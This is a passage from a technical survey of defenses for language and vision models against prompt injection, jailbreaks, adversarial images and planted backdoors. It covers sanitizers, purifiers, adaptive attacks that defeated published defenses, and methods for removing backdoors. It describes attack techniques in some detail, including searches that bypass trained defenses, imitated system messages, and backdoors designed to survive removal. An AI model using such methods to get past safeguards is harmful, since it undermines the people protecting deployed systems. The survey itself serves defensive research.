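Because a faithful paraphrase of an injected instruction is still an instruction, several defenses from 2025 and 2026 try to remove instructions from untrusted data before the model reads it. Their hardened distribution is data that contains only information.

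These defenses differ in how much of the data they preserve. The sanitizer in *CausalArmor* (2026) is a language model that is given the user's request and keeps only facts relevant to it. The firewall in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also uses a language model that is given the user's task, but it removes only instructions unrelated to that task. It keeps personal information and the original format, so a program that takes a list of bank transactions as input still gets one.

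Other designs delete parts of the text and leave the rest word for word. This is useful for contracts, code and quotations, where exact wording matters, as long as the defense deletes the right parts. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) starts from one suspicious sentence and also deletes suspicious neighbors. *PISanitizer* (2025) removes individual tokens from long documents, and aims to take little time compared with what the model needs to write its answer.

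Unlike a paraphraser, all of these defenses have to decide which instructions are hostile. This is hard because ordinary documents also contain many instructions. If a user asks an assistant to carry out the errands listed in an email, the defense must not remove the list. If a language model removes the hostile instructions, an attacker can try to influence that model too, as the Purple Problem attack influenced ChatGPT.

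*SPILLWAY* (2026) avoids the last difficulty by using fixed rules instead of a language model. It removes forged markers of who is speaking, along with text that addresses the agent about its task or dictates a function call. When it finds text addressing the agent, it deletes everything from there to the end of the tool's output. An attacker can't use instructions to change what a fixed rule does, but can write something that no rule matches. One rule looks for the template that a benchmark uses for its own injections, so a good score on that benchmark would be weak evidence that the rules stop attackers who don't use the template. Another rule removes any claim that a payee's account has changed, together with the new account number. This stops a common kind of fraud, but it also removes the number when the change is real.

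### What paraphrasing costs

Jain and colleagues found that paraphrasing ordinary prompts made answers about 10% worse by a standard measure for Vicuna and Alpaca, and 15% worse for Guanaco. Part of the loss may have come from ChatGPT, which wrote the paraphrases, occasionally answering a prompt instead of restating it. Vicuna then received that answer as the user's message and thanked the user for the information. The researchers also limited each paraphrase to 100 tokens, or roughly 75 English words, so a longer prompt would have lost most of its detail. They suspected that paraphrasing would do more harm to prompts containing worked examples.

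Shi and colleagues found no such loss on Gemini. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash summarize 1,000 spam emails in response to ten prompts, and an automated rater scored the results. The average score was 0.287 without paraphrasing and 0.305 with it. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the score rose from 0.297 to 0.316.

Summarizing is an easy test for a paraphraser, though, because a summary doesn't depend on the exact wording of an email. Shi and colleagues expect a substantial loss on complicated or detailed prompts and say their data may not have captured it. Some tasks depend entirely on the wording. If a user asks a model to correct the grammar of an essay, a paraphraser may fix the mistakes first, so the model can't point them out. A paraphraser could also make an answer useless by changing a digit in an account number or renaming a variable in a program.

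Paraphrasing can change the meaning of even short questions. Shafran and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase a question that asked why people celebrate the festival of Holi and ended with the words "in hindi". GPT-4 translated the question into Hindi, and Llama 2 then explained the Jewish festival of Passover. Across six models, between 5% and 14% of questions that had received an answer no longer did after paraphrasing. Between 6% and 10% received an answer only after paraphrasing, but a user can't predict when it will help.

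Paraphrasing also delays every answer. A service can run a filter while the model is writing and discard the answer if the filter finds an attack, but the paraphraser has to finish before the model can start. Shafran and colleagues note that a call to a commercial model can take several seconds even when it returns only a few tokens. A smaller paraphraser would use less compute, but Shi and colleagues warn that it might miss more details in a prompt.

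## Training the model for what the map produces

DiffPure-VLM, a 2025 defense for models that read both images and text, uses a map and also trains the model on the kind of input the map produces. A diffusion purifier turns the attacker's changes to an image into something close to random noise, and the developers train the model beforehand to stay safe when images are noisy. In the paraphrasing experiment, Alpaca had no training for the kind of input its map produced, so it complied with plain harmful requests even after the map had removed the attack strings.

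In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) tested the defense on three open models. The attacker alters an image so that a model given the image and a text prompt writes abusive text. The test uses 1,200 prompts that tend to draw toxic replies, and an attack succeeds if an automatic rater scores the reply above 0.5 on any of several kinds of toxicity. By this measure, one of the models, MiniGPT-4, failed on 34.8% of the prompts even with an ordinary image.

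### Noise as the known threat

Adding Gaussian noise to the image raised MiniGPT-4's failure rate to 44.1%, even though the noise was not designed to attack the model. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training that includes few noisy images. Four newer models had the same weakness, with failure rates rising by 1.0 to 7.6 percentage points at a similar noise level.

Putting a purifier in front of such a model replaces one threat with another that the model also handles badly. Wang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each model on 6,467 examples. About 2,000 were safety examples, and the rest were ordinary tasks, such as answering questions about charts, to keep the model useful. Half of the safety examples came with an image related to the request. The others had an unrelated image or none, because an attacker's image may have nothing to do with the text. During training, they added Gaussian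 noise to an image 70% of the time, with a standard deviation chosen at random between 0.01 and 0.15 on a scale where color values run from 0 to 1. Training took about three hours on one graphics card.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded on MiniGPT-4 when the attacker could change each color value by up to 32 out of 255. The purifier used 50 noise steps, a third of DiffPure's usual setting for photographs of this kind.

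| | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No purification | 59.4% | 53.7% |
| Purification | 45.5% | 13.6% |

Purification alone lowered the success rate by 14 points and fine-tuning alone by 6, but together they lowered it by 46. The known threat here is an ordinary image with Gaussian noise. Fine-tuning cut the failure rate on such images from 44.1% to 16.5%, and in both cases the purified attacks did about as well as plain noise. The other models show the same pattern:

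| Model | Ordinary image with noise | Purified attack | Residual gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniGPT-4, original | 44.1% | 45.5% | 1.4 |
| MiniGPT-4, fine-tuned with noise | 16.5% | 13.6% | −2.9 |
| LLaVA-v1.5, fine-tuned without noise | 52.3% | 51.1% | −1.2 |
| LLaVA-v1.5, fine-tuned with noise | 42.3% | 43.9% | 1.6 |
| InternVL2, fine-tuned with noise | 34.5% | 33.4% | −1.1 |

The gaps are all within three points, about what chance could produce with 1,200 prompts. Against these attacks, the reduction worked on every model, and the differences in safety came from how well each model handled noise. LLaVA still failed more than 40% of the time after fine-tuning, and a better purifier would hardly have helped.

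Much of MiniGPT-4's improvement came from the safety examples rather than the noise, because its failure rate on clean images also fell, from 34.8% to 16.0%. Training with noise seems to account for a smaller part, since noise raised the failure rate by 9.3 points before fine-tuning and by only 0.5 afterwards. On InternVL2, noise raised the failure rate by 12.2 points after fine-tuning on an older safety dataset without noise, and by 4.6 points after the new training. The two datasets also contain different safety examples, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training with noise.

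Fine-tuning had little effect on usefulness. On a general test of image understanding, MiniGPT-4's score stayed at about 27, while InternVL2's fell from 60 to 56 and LLaVA's from 33 to 30. The models were tested on clean images without the purifier, which could lower the scores further by blurring small text or other details.

### Is the leftover really Gaussian?

The defense assumes that what remains of an attack after purification resembles the noise used in training. To check this, Wang and colleagues subtracted the original clean image from the purified one and ran two tests on the difference.

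*Kurtosis* measures how common extreme values are. It is the average fourth power of a value's distance from the mean, in standard deviations, and equals 3 for a Gaussian distribution. Wang and colleagues accepted anything between 3 and 6. The *quantile test* sorts the values and compares each with the value a Gaussian would have at the same rank. The root-mean-square gap had to be at most 0.01. The attacker's original changes were clearly not Gaussian, but the difference typically passed both tests after 50 to 150 purification steps. With 500 steps, the purifier changed the picture itself.

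The range for kurtosis is wide. The Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and much heavier tails than a Gaussian, has a kurtosis of exactly 6. A bigger problem is that both tests ignore where the values are in the image. Perfectly Gaussian values arranged from darkest in the top left corner to brightest in the bottom right would pass both tests, even though they form a smooth gradient rather than noise. An attack depends on how its values are arranged, and one of the purifier training methods described earlier deliberately gives an attack Gaussian values while keeping some of its structure.

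Wang and colleagues also ran a more informative test, which does depend on the arrangement of the values. They used the part of MiniGPT-4 that converts images into an internal description. With 50 to 150 steps, the description of a purified attack was similar to that of the clean image with an equal amount of Gaussian noise, and the description of the unpurified attack was less similar. However, an attack may need only a small difference in the description to succeed.

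Fifty purification steps did not fully remove stronger attacks. When the attacker could change each value by up to 64 steps, the attack success rate on the fine-tuned MiniGPT-4 was 30.3% after 50 purification steps, a residual gap of 14 points. After 100 purification steps, the rate fell to 10.6%. Wang and colleagues explain that what remains of such strong attacks isn't Gaussian after only 50 steps, although another part of their appendix describes it as Gaussian-like. In the same setting, the rate on the original model was 44.5%, almost exactly the rate for plain noise. The original model may have failed so often on noise that the remains of the attack made no visible difference. If so, a small residual gap on a model this vulnerable to noise is poor evidence that the map works.

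### Attackers who ignore the purifier

Wang and colleagues describe attacking the models alone and then purifying the attack images. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports an attack optimized through the purifier and the model together. They don't say whether they prepared new attack images for the fine-tuned models. The 13.6% is therefore the success rate of an attacker who doesn't plan for the purifier, and one who did would probably succeed more often. In the tests of secret purifiers described earlier, attacks on DiffPure succeeded about ten times as often when the attacker prepared for purification.

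Training on noise might not stop an end-to-end attack. In the bound p + d + m, the training lowers p, the failure rate on noisy images. An end-to-end attack raises d by searching for images whose purified versions still have a pattern unlike random noise. The 14-point gap against strong attacks suggests that such images exist.

Training a classifier on purified images can make a large difference. In *PurSAMERE*, Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026) use a purifier that searches near the input for an image that a denoiser reconstructs well after random noise is added. The search also favors images whose close neighbors are reconstructed well, to avoid isolated points where the denoiser happens to be wrong. They train the classifier on equal parts clean images and purified copies of them, so the training requires no attacks. The purifier's random numbers are fixed and the attacker knows them.

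The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 brightness steps. The search radius is the largest ℓ2 distance the purifier may move an image.

| Search radius | No attack | Attacker ignores the purifier | Attacker knows the purifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 91% | 88% | 48% |
| 2.5 | 88% | 87% | 63% |
| 3 | 86% | 84% | 69% |

A defender who tested only against attackers unaware of the purifier would choose a radius of 2, which is the worst choice against an adaptive attacker. At that radius, the residual gap is 3 points against unaware attackers and 43 points against adaptive ones. DiffPure-VLM has so far been tested only against unaware attackers.

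The classifier was trained on images purified at a radius of 3, so the most robust setting is also the one where the training matches the map. But all three settings use the same classifier, so we can't tell from the table how much the training contributed. Even the 69% may be too high, because Hoang and colleagues calculated the attack's gradients as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. The same approximation had made DiffPure look much safer than it was.

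### Training on the map's own output

Wang and colleagues trained on plain Gaussian noise, which only approximates what their purifier produces. They note, for instance, that the purifier has to shrink and enlarge images, which can leave artifacts that the training didn't include. Training on the map's actual output avoids this problem, but some of those outputs no longer match their labels.

*Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* deals with such images in randomized smoothing. The method adds noise to each training image several times, denoises every copy, and keeps the copies that the classifier still labels correctly. If there are none, it keeps the copy to which the classifier assigns the highest probability of being the right class. It also trains on adversarially altered copies, but only for images whose denoised copies all kept their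 class. The selection addresses m, the probability that the map changes the right answer. If a denoiser has turned a dog into a cat, training the classifier to call the result a dog would make it worse at recognizing cats.

The training helps more when there is more noise, and larger radii need more noise. At a radius of 2.0, it raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 29.5% to 39.4%, a bigger gain than at the smaller radii reported earlier. The fine-tuning changed about 1% of the classifier's parameters. The certified accuracies come from a proof, so they hold against end-to-end attacks within the radius.

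One weakness of the method is that the classifier selects its own training images. It may discard a difficult picture of a dog that any person would recognize, and so never learn to handle similar ones. The method repeats the selection throughout training, so the classifier can accept more images as it improves.

A defender can also leave the model unchanged and fit the map to it, as *Denoised Smoothing* did with its custom denoisers. This is the only option when the model belongs to someone else. *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)* (2024) freezes the classifier and trains the purifier to produce realistic images that the classifier labels correctly under attack. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) generates attacks against the purifier and classifier together, then trains the purifier on them. Like ADBM, both methods require the defender to choose attacks in advance, and an attacker can prepare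 new ones after training ends.

### Several kinds of alteration at once

Without a map, a developer has to train the model on each kind of alteration separately, and training against one kind can conflict with training against another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that this conflict occurs in a simple task with two kinds of attack. The first can change every number in the input, but only slightly, under the ℓ∞ limit used in most of the tests above. The second has a limit on the sum of the sizes of all the changes, called the *ℓ1 norm*, so it can change a few numbers a lot.

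In their task, the classifier must predict a hidden label, either +1 or −1, from one strong clue and many weak ones. Suppose the strong clue equals the label 95% of the time, and there are 10,000 weak clues, each equal to 0.03 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak clue is nearly useless, but the sum of all 10,000 averages 300 times the label with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

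An attacker who may change every number by 0.06 can reverse the sum of the weak clues but can't flip the strong one. An attacker who may make changes adding up to 2 can flip the strong clue but barely affect the sum. A classifier that relies on the strong clue therefore resists only the first attack, and one that relies on the weak clues resists only the second. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier for this task can have an average error below 50% across the two attacks, which is no better than always answering +1.

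Results on real images are less extreme. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, training on several kinds of attack usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error compared with training on each kind alone. Training on three kinds at once went much worse on the digits. The network appeared to resist all three, but training had made its gradients useless to attackers, and its accuracy fell to 52% under attacks that don't use gradients.

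An attacker can also combine kinds of perturbation. Tramèr and Boneh showed that adding a little noise to a slightly rotated image can be a stronger attack than using all the allowed noise or all the allowed rotation alone. A model that withstands each kind separately may therefore fail against a mixture.

If a map could turn every kind of alteration into the same kind of noise, the model would have to handle only one threat and could avoid this conflict. Patil, Tuttle and colleagues partly achieved this in *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021). They put a layer of random noise in front of a classifier, learned how much noise to add to each color value, and trained the pair on ℓ∞ attacks. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row counts an image only if the classifier withstands all three kinds of attack on it.

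| Test | Training on ℓ∞ attacks | The same with the noise layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 84.6% | 83.0% |
| ℓ∞ attack | 48.8% | 44.8% |
| ℓ2 attack | 62.3% | 68.6% |
| ℓ1 attack | 15.0% | 40.1% |
| All three | 15.0% | 35.6% |

The evidence is better than for DiffPure-VLM, because Patil and colleagues attacked the noise layer and classifier together and averaged over eight draws of noise at every step. The method relies on some information about other attacks, though, because it uses ℓ2 attacks to decide where to put the noise.

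Training on ℓ∞ attacks also seems to make the other kinds of attack more alike. In an ordinary network, effective ℓ∞ and ℓ1 alterations were spread across almost all of the roughly 3,000 possible directions. After training on ℓ∞ attacks, all three kinds were concentrated in about 250 directions. Noise that covers those directions is therefore useful against all three.

Training directly on all three kinds still gave the best result, 47.0%, but took about four times as long. With a similar training time, it reached 33.3%, slightly less than the noise layer did. Patil and colleagues leave rotations and texture changes to later work, and there is no obvious reason why a model trained on noise would withstand them.

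### When the known threat changes

Developers have also trained language models on known attacks, usually without a map that turns new attacks into known ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works against adaptive attackers, using twelve published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defenses, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

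The attacks came from four kinds of search, all of which propose a prompt, score the result, keep the best attempts and revise them:

- Gradient methods calculate which tokens to change.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks, rewarding it for those that come closer to succeeding.
- An evolutionary search has a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts.
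- In a competition with $20,000 in prizes, more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand.

Three of the twelve defenses relied on training against known attacks. Circuit Breakers, a defense against jailbreaks, failed 100% of the time against attacks that used reinforcement learning. StruQ, a defense against prompt injection, failed in every case tested. Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore injected instructions. Its reported attack success rate was 2% on a fixed set of attacks against AI agents, but the evolutionary search succeeded 96% of the time.

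Meta SecAlign's training did raise the median number of queries in a successful search, from 14 for the ordinary Llama model to 37. This could matter for a service that blocks users after a few suspicious attempts, but the search was allowed up to 800 queries. The training also did not visibly reduce the model's performance on ordinary tasks, whereas several of the filters in the study made agents much less useful.

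The model was trained against a narrower threat than the one it later faced. Its developers used injections written from templates, in tasks where the model didn't operate any tools. In the test, the model was an agent with tools, and the search could produce any injection that worked. The fine-tuned MiniGPT-4 had a similar problem when attack images weren't purified first. It had been trained to handle noise, and the attacks still succeeded 53.7% of the time.

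StruQ has something like a map, a filter that removes reserved markers from untrusted data before the model reads it. Its training relies on those markers to separate data from instructions. But most of the successful attacks on StruQ imitated a system message in ordinary text, which the filter doesn't remove. These attacks differed from the known threat, which was an instruction that looked like data.

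Nasr and colleagues compare these results with earlier work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed and only training that generated new attacks against the current model at every step worked. By that standard, the attacks that *AMRM-Pure* prepares before training are a weaker basis than attacks generated during training. For language models, automatic searches miss some attacks that people find. On 29 agent tasks that both people and the evolutionary search attempted, the search succeeded on 69% and at least one person succeeded on every task.

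The comparison puts the search at some disadvantage because it made one attempt at each task, while many people tried independently. Among the people who attempted all 29 tasks, the best succeeded on 75%.

### Are new jailbreaks made of old parts?

Nasr and colleagues write that existing attack ideas were enough once they adapted them carefully to each defense. This fits a more hopeful hypothesis that Mahavir Dabas and colleagues proposed in 2025 under the name "Adversarial Déjà Vu". Under this hypothesis, new jailbreaks mostly recombine skills that earlier jailbreaks used, such as giving the model a role or splitting a request into harmless-looking parts. If so, a developer could prepare for future jailbreaks by training on combinations of the known skills.

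Dabas and colleagues examined 32 papers on jailbreaks published over two years. They used a language model to extract the skills each attack used, then applied *dictionary learning* to find a smaller set of basic skills, the dictionary, such that a sum of only a few of them approximates each extracted skill. They then tested whether basic skills from earlier attacks could also account for later attacks. A few usually could, and the fit improved as the dictionary covered more of the earlier skills.

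They also trained models on varied combinations of the basic skills instead of complete known attacks. This made the models more robust to jailbreaks that weren't in the training set, including multi-turn ones, without greatly increasing how often they refused harmless requests. Covering more skills helped more than adding examples of the same skills.

The training results are better evidence for the hypothesis than the dictionary. Researchers who publish jailbreaks read each other's work, so their attacks would share parts even if other attackers were more inventive. Broad descriptions such as "hides the purpose of the request" fit almost any jailbreak, and a larger dictionary will nearly always describe new items better.

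Even if the hypothesis is right, a model trained this way may not be safe. With 100 basic skills, there are about 3.9 million combinations of four, and each can be worded in many ways. Training can cover only a small sample, and an adaptive attacker will search for combinations where the model didn't generalize. Tramèr and Boneh's result for noise and rotation shows that a mixture can be stronger than either of its parts. The most useful test would be to run searches like those of Nasr and colleagues against both a model trained on combinations and an ordinary model, and compare how many queries they need.

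*Safety steering* pushes a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt, toward refusal when they look like the result of a jailbreak. Most versions learn from a fixed collection of jailbreaks and can fail on new ones. *Steering Beyond the Support*, from ICML 2026, instead searches the model's activations for directions that could correspond to a jailbreak and uses them to simulate jailbroken states for training. The method needs no examples of jailbreak prompts or knowledge of how they work.

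This approach would succeed if many different prompts led to similar activations, because the model would then reduce unknown attacks to a few known states. Many jailbreaks weaken the same internal signal that normally leads a model to refuse. But different kinds of jailbreak rely on different features of the prompt, so a defense trained on simulated states could miss an attack that produces a state that was not simulated.

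## Turning unknown backdoors into known ones

A defender may suspect that a model has a backdoor without knowing the trigger or its effect. Adversarial training and added noise do not reliably stop such a backdoor, but the defender can plant a second one, with a known trigger and effect, and use it to weaken or remove the attacker's.

### Triggers that the defender adds

Early defenses of this kind still mapped each input to a new one. *Mitigating Backdoor Attack by Injecting Proactive Defensive Backdoor* (Wei, Zha and Wu, 2024) introduces PDB, a method for training an image classifier on data that an attacker may have poisoned. PDB adds a trigger to a set of clean images and labels each with the next class, h(y) = (y + 1) mod K, where K is the number of classes. After training, the defender adds the trigger to every incoming image and subtracts one from the predicted class. The model should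 classify an image of class 3 as 4, which the defender reads as 3.

If an image also contains the attacker's trigger, the two triggers lead to different answers. The defender controls the training and can make the defensive trigger stronger, for example by showing the model each defensive image five times per round. The defensive trigger is a patch with a brightness of 2, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1, so an attacker can't reproduce it in an ordinary image.

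On CIFAR-10, PDB cut the average success rate of seven attacks from 95% to 0.7%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 92.9% to 91.4%. The classifier may still have been wrong on some of the other 99.3% of attacked images, because an attack counts as successful only if the final answer is the attacker's target class. If the attacker's trigger overrode the defender's and the model produced the target, class 0, subtracting one would give class 9, which is still wrong.

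An earlier method, *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game*, had to detect suspicious training images before adding the defensive trigger to them. In Wei and colleagues' tests, the attack success rate after this defense was 12% on CIFAR-10 and 99% on Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes.

Free text has no "next class", so *P2P* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea for language models. The defense adds a harmless trigger to every prompt and trains the model to respond with new labels, or with a fixed prefix when the task is to write text. On SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative, it reduced the success rate of six attacks on Llama 3.1 from nearly 100% to between 4% and 11%.

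### Imitating the attacker's trigger

PDB and P2P are for defenders who train the model themselves. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simulate and Eliminate*, start from a model that already has a backdoor. Their method, SANDE, has two stages:

- Search for a "parrot prompt" p that imitates the unknown trigger. It consists of adjustable numbers placed where the model's representation of extra words would go. The search leaves the model unchanged and minimizes −log Pr(r | p, x), where x is a clean prompt and r is the attacker's response.
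- Keep p fixed and train the model to give the normal answer y instead, by minimizing −log Pr(y | p, x).

On two small models, this cut attack success from about 100% to below 0.4%, while ordinary fine-tuning on clean data left it at 95% or more. Scores on a science test fell by up to seven points. The defender also has to know at least the first token of the attacker's response, and the method assumes this response always comes at the start of the answer.

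### Planting two backdoors and removing them

Locphylax, the method Lin and colleagues presented in *Backdoor Collapse*, needs only the model's parameters and some clean data, not the backdoor's trigger or response.

In the first stage, the defender chooses two triggers, t1 and t2, and fine-tunes the suspect model on three sets of examples. The clean set D_c has normal answers. The sets D_t1 and D_t2 contain the triggers, and their answers are all the same meaningless stock reply. The loss is

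L_inj = Σ ℓ(f(x), y) over D_c + Σ ℓ(f(x), y) over D_t1 + Σ ℓ(f(x), y) over D_t2,

where ℓ measures how far the model's answer is from the one in the dataset.

A second loss pulls the two triggers together inside the model. For each triggered example, it takes the list of numbers that the model's final layer computes at the last token. It then adds up the average squared distance of each trigger's examples from their own center and from the other trigger's center. This simplifies to

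L_cluster = 2(V₁ + V₂ + ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two centers and V₁ and V₂ measure how widely the examples spread around them. Minimizing it makes each group tighter and moves the groups toward each other. The total loss is L_inj + α · L_cluster, where α is a power of ten that gives the two parts a similar size at the start. If they begin at 3 and 400, α is 0.01.

Neither loss includes the attacker's trigger, which the defender doesn't know. Lin and colleagues still found that planting the new backdoors changed the attacker's backdoor. In one test, the attacker's trigger originally made Qwen 2.5 add a word to the start of its answers. After the defender planted the new backdoors, that trigger tended to produce the defender's stock reply, and its final-layer representations joined the cluster. In the middle layers, the representations of the different triggers remained scattered.

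The second stage trains the stock reply away:

L_correction = E[ℓ(f(x), y)] + E[ℓ(f(x′), y)].

The first average is over clean examples x, and the second over examples x′ that contain a trigger and are now paired with their normal answers y. If the attacker's trigger produces the stock reply through the same mechanism as the defender's triggers, this training should disable all three triggers.

### Results by trigger type

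Lin and colleagues tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on SST-2. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the three models. Fine-Mixing blends the suspect model's parameters with those of a clean original and then fine-tunes the result.

| Defense | One-word trigger | Phrase | Paragraph | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 92% | 99% | 98% | 96.4% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 55% | 69% | 97% | 73.8% |
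| PDB | 13% | 26% | 57% | 32.3% |
| Fine-Mixing | 9% | 21% | 25% | 18.5% |
| Locphylax | 5% | 3% | 5% | 4.4% |

With Locphylax, accuracy on clean reviews never fell by more than 0.5 percentage points and rose slightly on average. According to the abstract, its advantage over other methods is 28% to 69%, but its lead over Fine-Mixing is only 14 points. Fine-Mixing, however, requires a clean copy of the original model, and Locphylax does not.

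Results varied around the averages, depending on the model and the trigger. Locphylax eliminated the phrase trigger on Llama and Qwen but left it working 9% of the time on Mistral. Fine-Mixing did better than Locphylax against the paragraph trigger on Mistral, leaving it working 4% of the time compared with 8%. Locphylax did worst against a trigger that consisted of a sentence structure instead of inserted words. In a test with harmful requests, that trigger still worked 23% of the time on Llama 3.

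Locphylax also worked against backdoors planted by corrupting the human feedback used to train the model or by editing its parameters directly. The attack success rate in these tests was at most about 8%.

### Why an unknown backdoor would join the others

Lin and colleagues attribute the clustering to overwriting. They argue that the new training is strong enough to replace the old backdoor's output, and that the representations move together because the outputs now match. Similar final-layer representations are nearly automatic once the outputs match, since a model computes its next token from them. It is harder to explain why training on two triggers should change the response to a third.

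Backdoors may respond to a much wider range of inputs than the attacker intended. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger also produced harmful responses. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues planted a backdoor in Llama 3.1 with a random string as its trigger, then tried a different made-up word that the model had never seen in training. The model complied with 33% of harmful requests containing that word, versus 5% of those with no trigger. When the attacker's trigger was a writing style or a sentence structure, the same word worked only 9% and 5% of the time, respectively.

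Another possibility is that different backdoors use the same parts of the model. Lin and colleagues tested this by disabling *attention heads*, the components that move information between words, one at a time. In a model backdoored through human feedback, disabling a head in layer 5 or 11 reduced the attack's success by 97% on average before they planted the new backdoors, but by only about 20% afterward. Disabling a head in layer 4 or 7 then reduced it by more than 90%. This is better evidence than the cluster plots because it shows that the attacker's trigger had come to depend on different parts of the model.

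### When the attacker has a different goal

Iwahana and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method, with one planted backdoor and no clustering loss. Both the attacker's trigger and the planted one made the model comply with harmful requests. Across three models and three types of trigger, planting and then removing the known backdoor reduced the attacker's success rate from 55–93% to 0–7%. The process took less than nine minutes on one graphics card. Fine-tuning Llama on refusals without planting a backdoor left the rate at 24–88%.

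With this version, sentence-structure triggers also worked 2% of the time or less, whereas one still worked 23% of the time after Locphylax. Matching the attacker's goal may matter more than matching the form of the trigger. When Iwahana and colleagues planted a backdoor that made the model insult the user, the attacker's trigger for harmful requests still worked 48% to 84% of the time after the removal. They conclude that the defender needs to know what the attacker wants.

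Lin and colleagues make no such assumption. In their SST-2 tests, though, the attacker's backdoor added a fixed word to the answer and the defender's replaced the answer with a fixed reply, so the two effects were fairly similar. The human-feedback backdoors are harder to reconcile with Iwahana and colleagues' conclusion, because they caused harmful answers and Locphylax still removed them. But the recovery stage probably taught those models to refuse harmful requests containing the defender's triggers, which could account for much of the improvement. Running that stage without first planting backdoors would show how much the planting contributes.

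Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted eight backdoors in the same model and removed one at a time. On Llama 3.1 8B, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also disabled one that switched it to French. So did removing the backdoors that changed the text to capitals or lowercase. Training on ordinary text for the same time had no such effect. However, two backdoors that produced a fixed sentence still worked after nearly any of the others was removed.

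To explain the difference, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the activations of every component of the model. They compared this profile with the one from removing the target backdoor directly. The closer the two profiles were, the less often the target backdoor still worked, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.95 on four models. The backdoor kept working almost perfectly until the similarity passed a threshold, and then its success rate dropped sharply. Removing a planted backdoor that only partly resembles the attacker's may therefore give no protection.

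Each of the eight triggers consisted of three rare words. As Bouger and colleagues acknowledge, the models may have partly learned to ignore that pattern, which wouldn't help against a different kind of trigger.

### Backdoors trained to stay apart

An attacker who knows the defense could run the whole procedure on a copy of the model and train the backdoor to survive it. This would be equivalent to an end-to-end attack on an input map. The defender's triggers are secret, but the attacker could prepare for many likely ones, much as attackers on image purifiers average over random numbers.

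Lin and colleagues did not test such an attack. Their "adaptive" attack makes the model refuse first and then give the harmful answer. Locphylax reduced its success rate to zero on both models tested, but with only 26 prompts, the true rate could be as high as 11%. The test was also fairly easy, since plain fine-tuning reduced the rate to 8% on Qwen. Iwahana and colleagues didn't test adaptive attacks either, but suggest that an attacker might train a backdoor to change the model's activations differently from the planted one. Bouger and colleagues warn that their findings could help an attacker do this.

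Attackers have already done something similar against other defenses. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) points out that they can suppress the internal differences between poisoned and ordinary images. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) gives a network an extra decoy branch meant to absorb the backdoor. An attack targeting this design still succeeded 99.8% of the time in the main branch, compared with 56% in the decoy.

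Some backdoors may stay separate from the planted ones without any such effort. Lin and colleagues found that prompts with triggers have representations outside the normal range, where the planted backdoors can cluster with them. *Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that a trigger makes a harmful prompt's representation resemble that of a harmless one. Both findings may be true of different backdoors, but a method that groups unusual representations together could miss a prompt whose representation looks ordinary.

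A backdoor may still be present even if its trigger no longer works. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense Through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu et al., 2024) describes attacks that revive backdoors after a defense has apparently removed them. Locphylax also has no proof of removal like the ones for linear and other simple functions. Its evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers knew the attacker's trigger and could check whether it still worked, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do.
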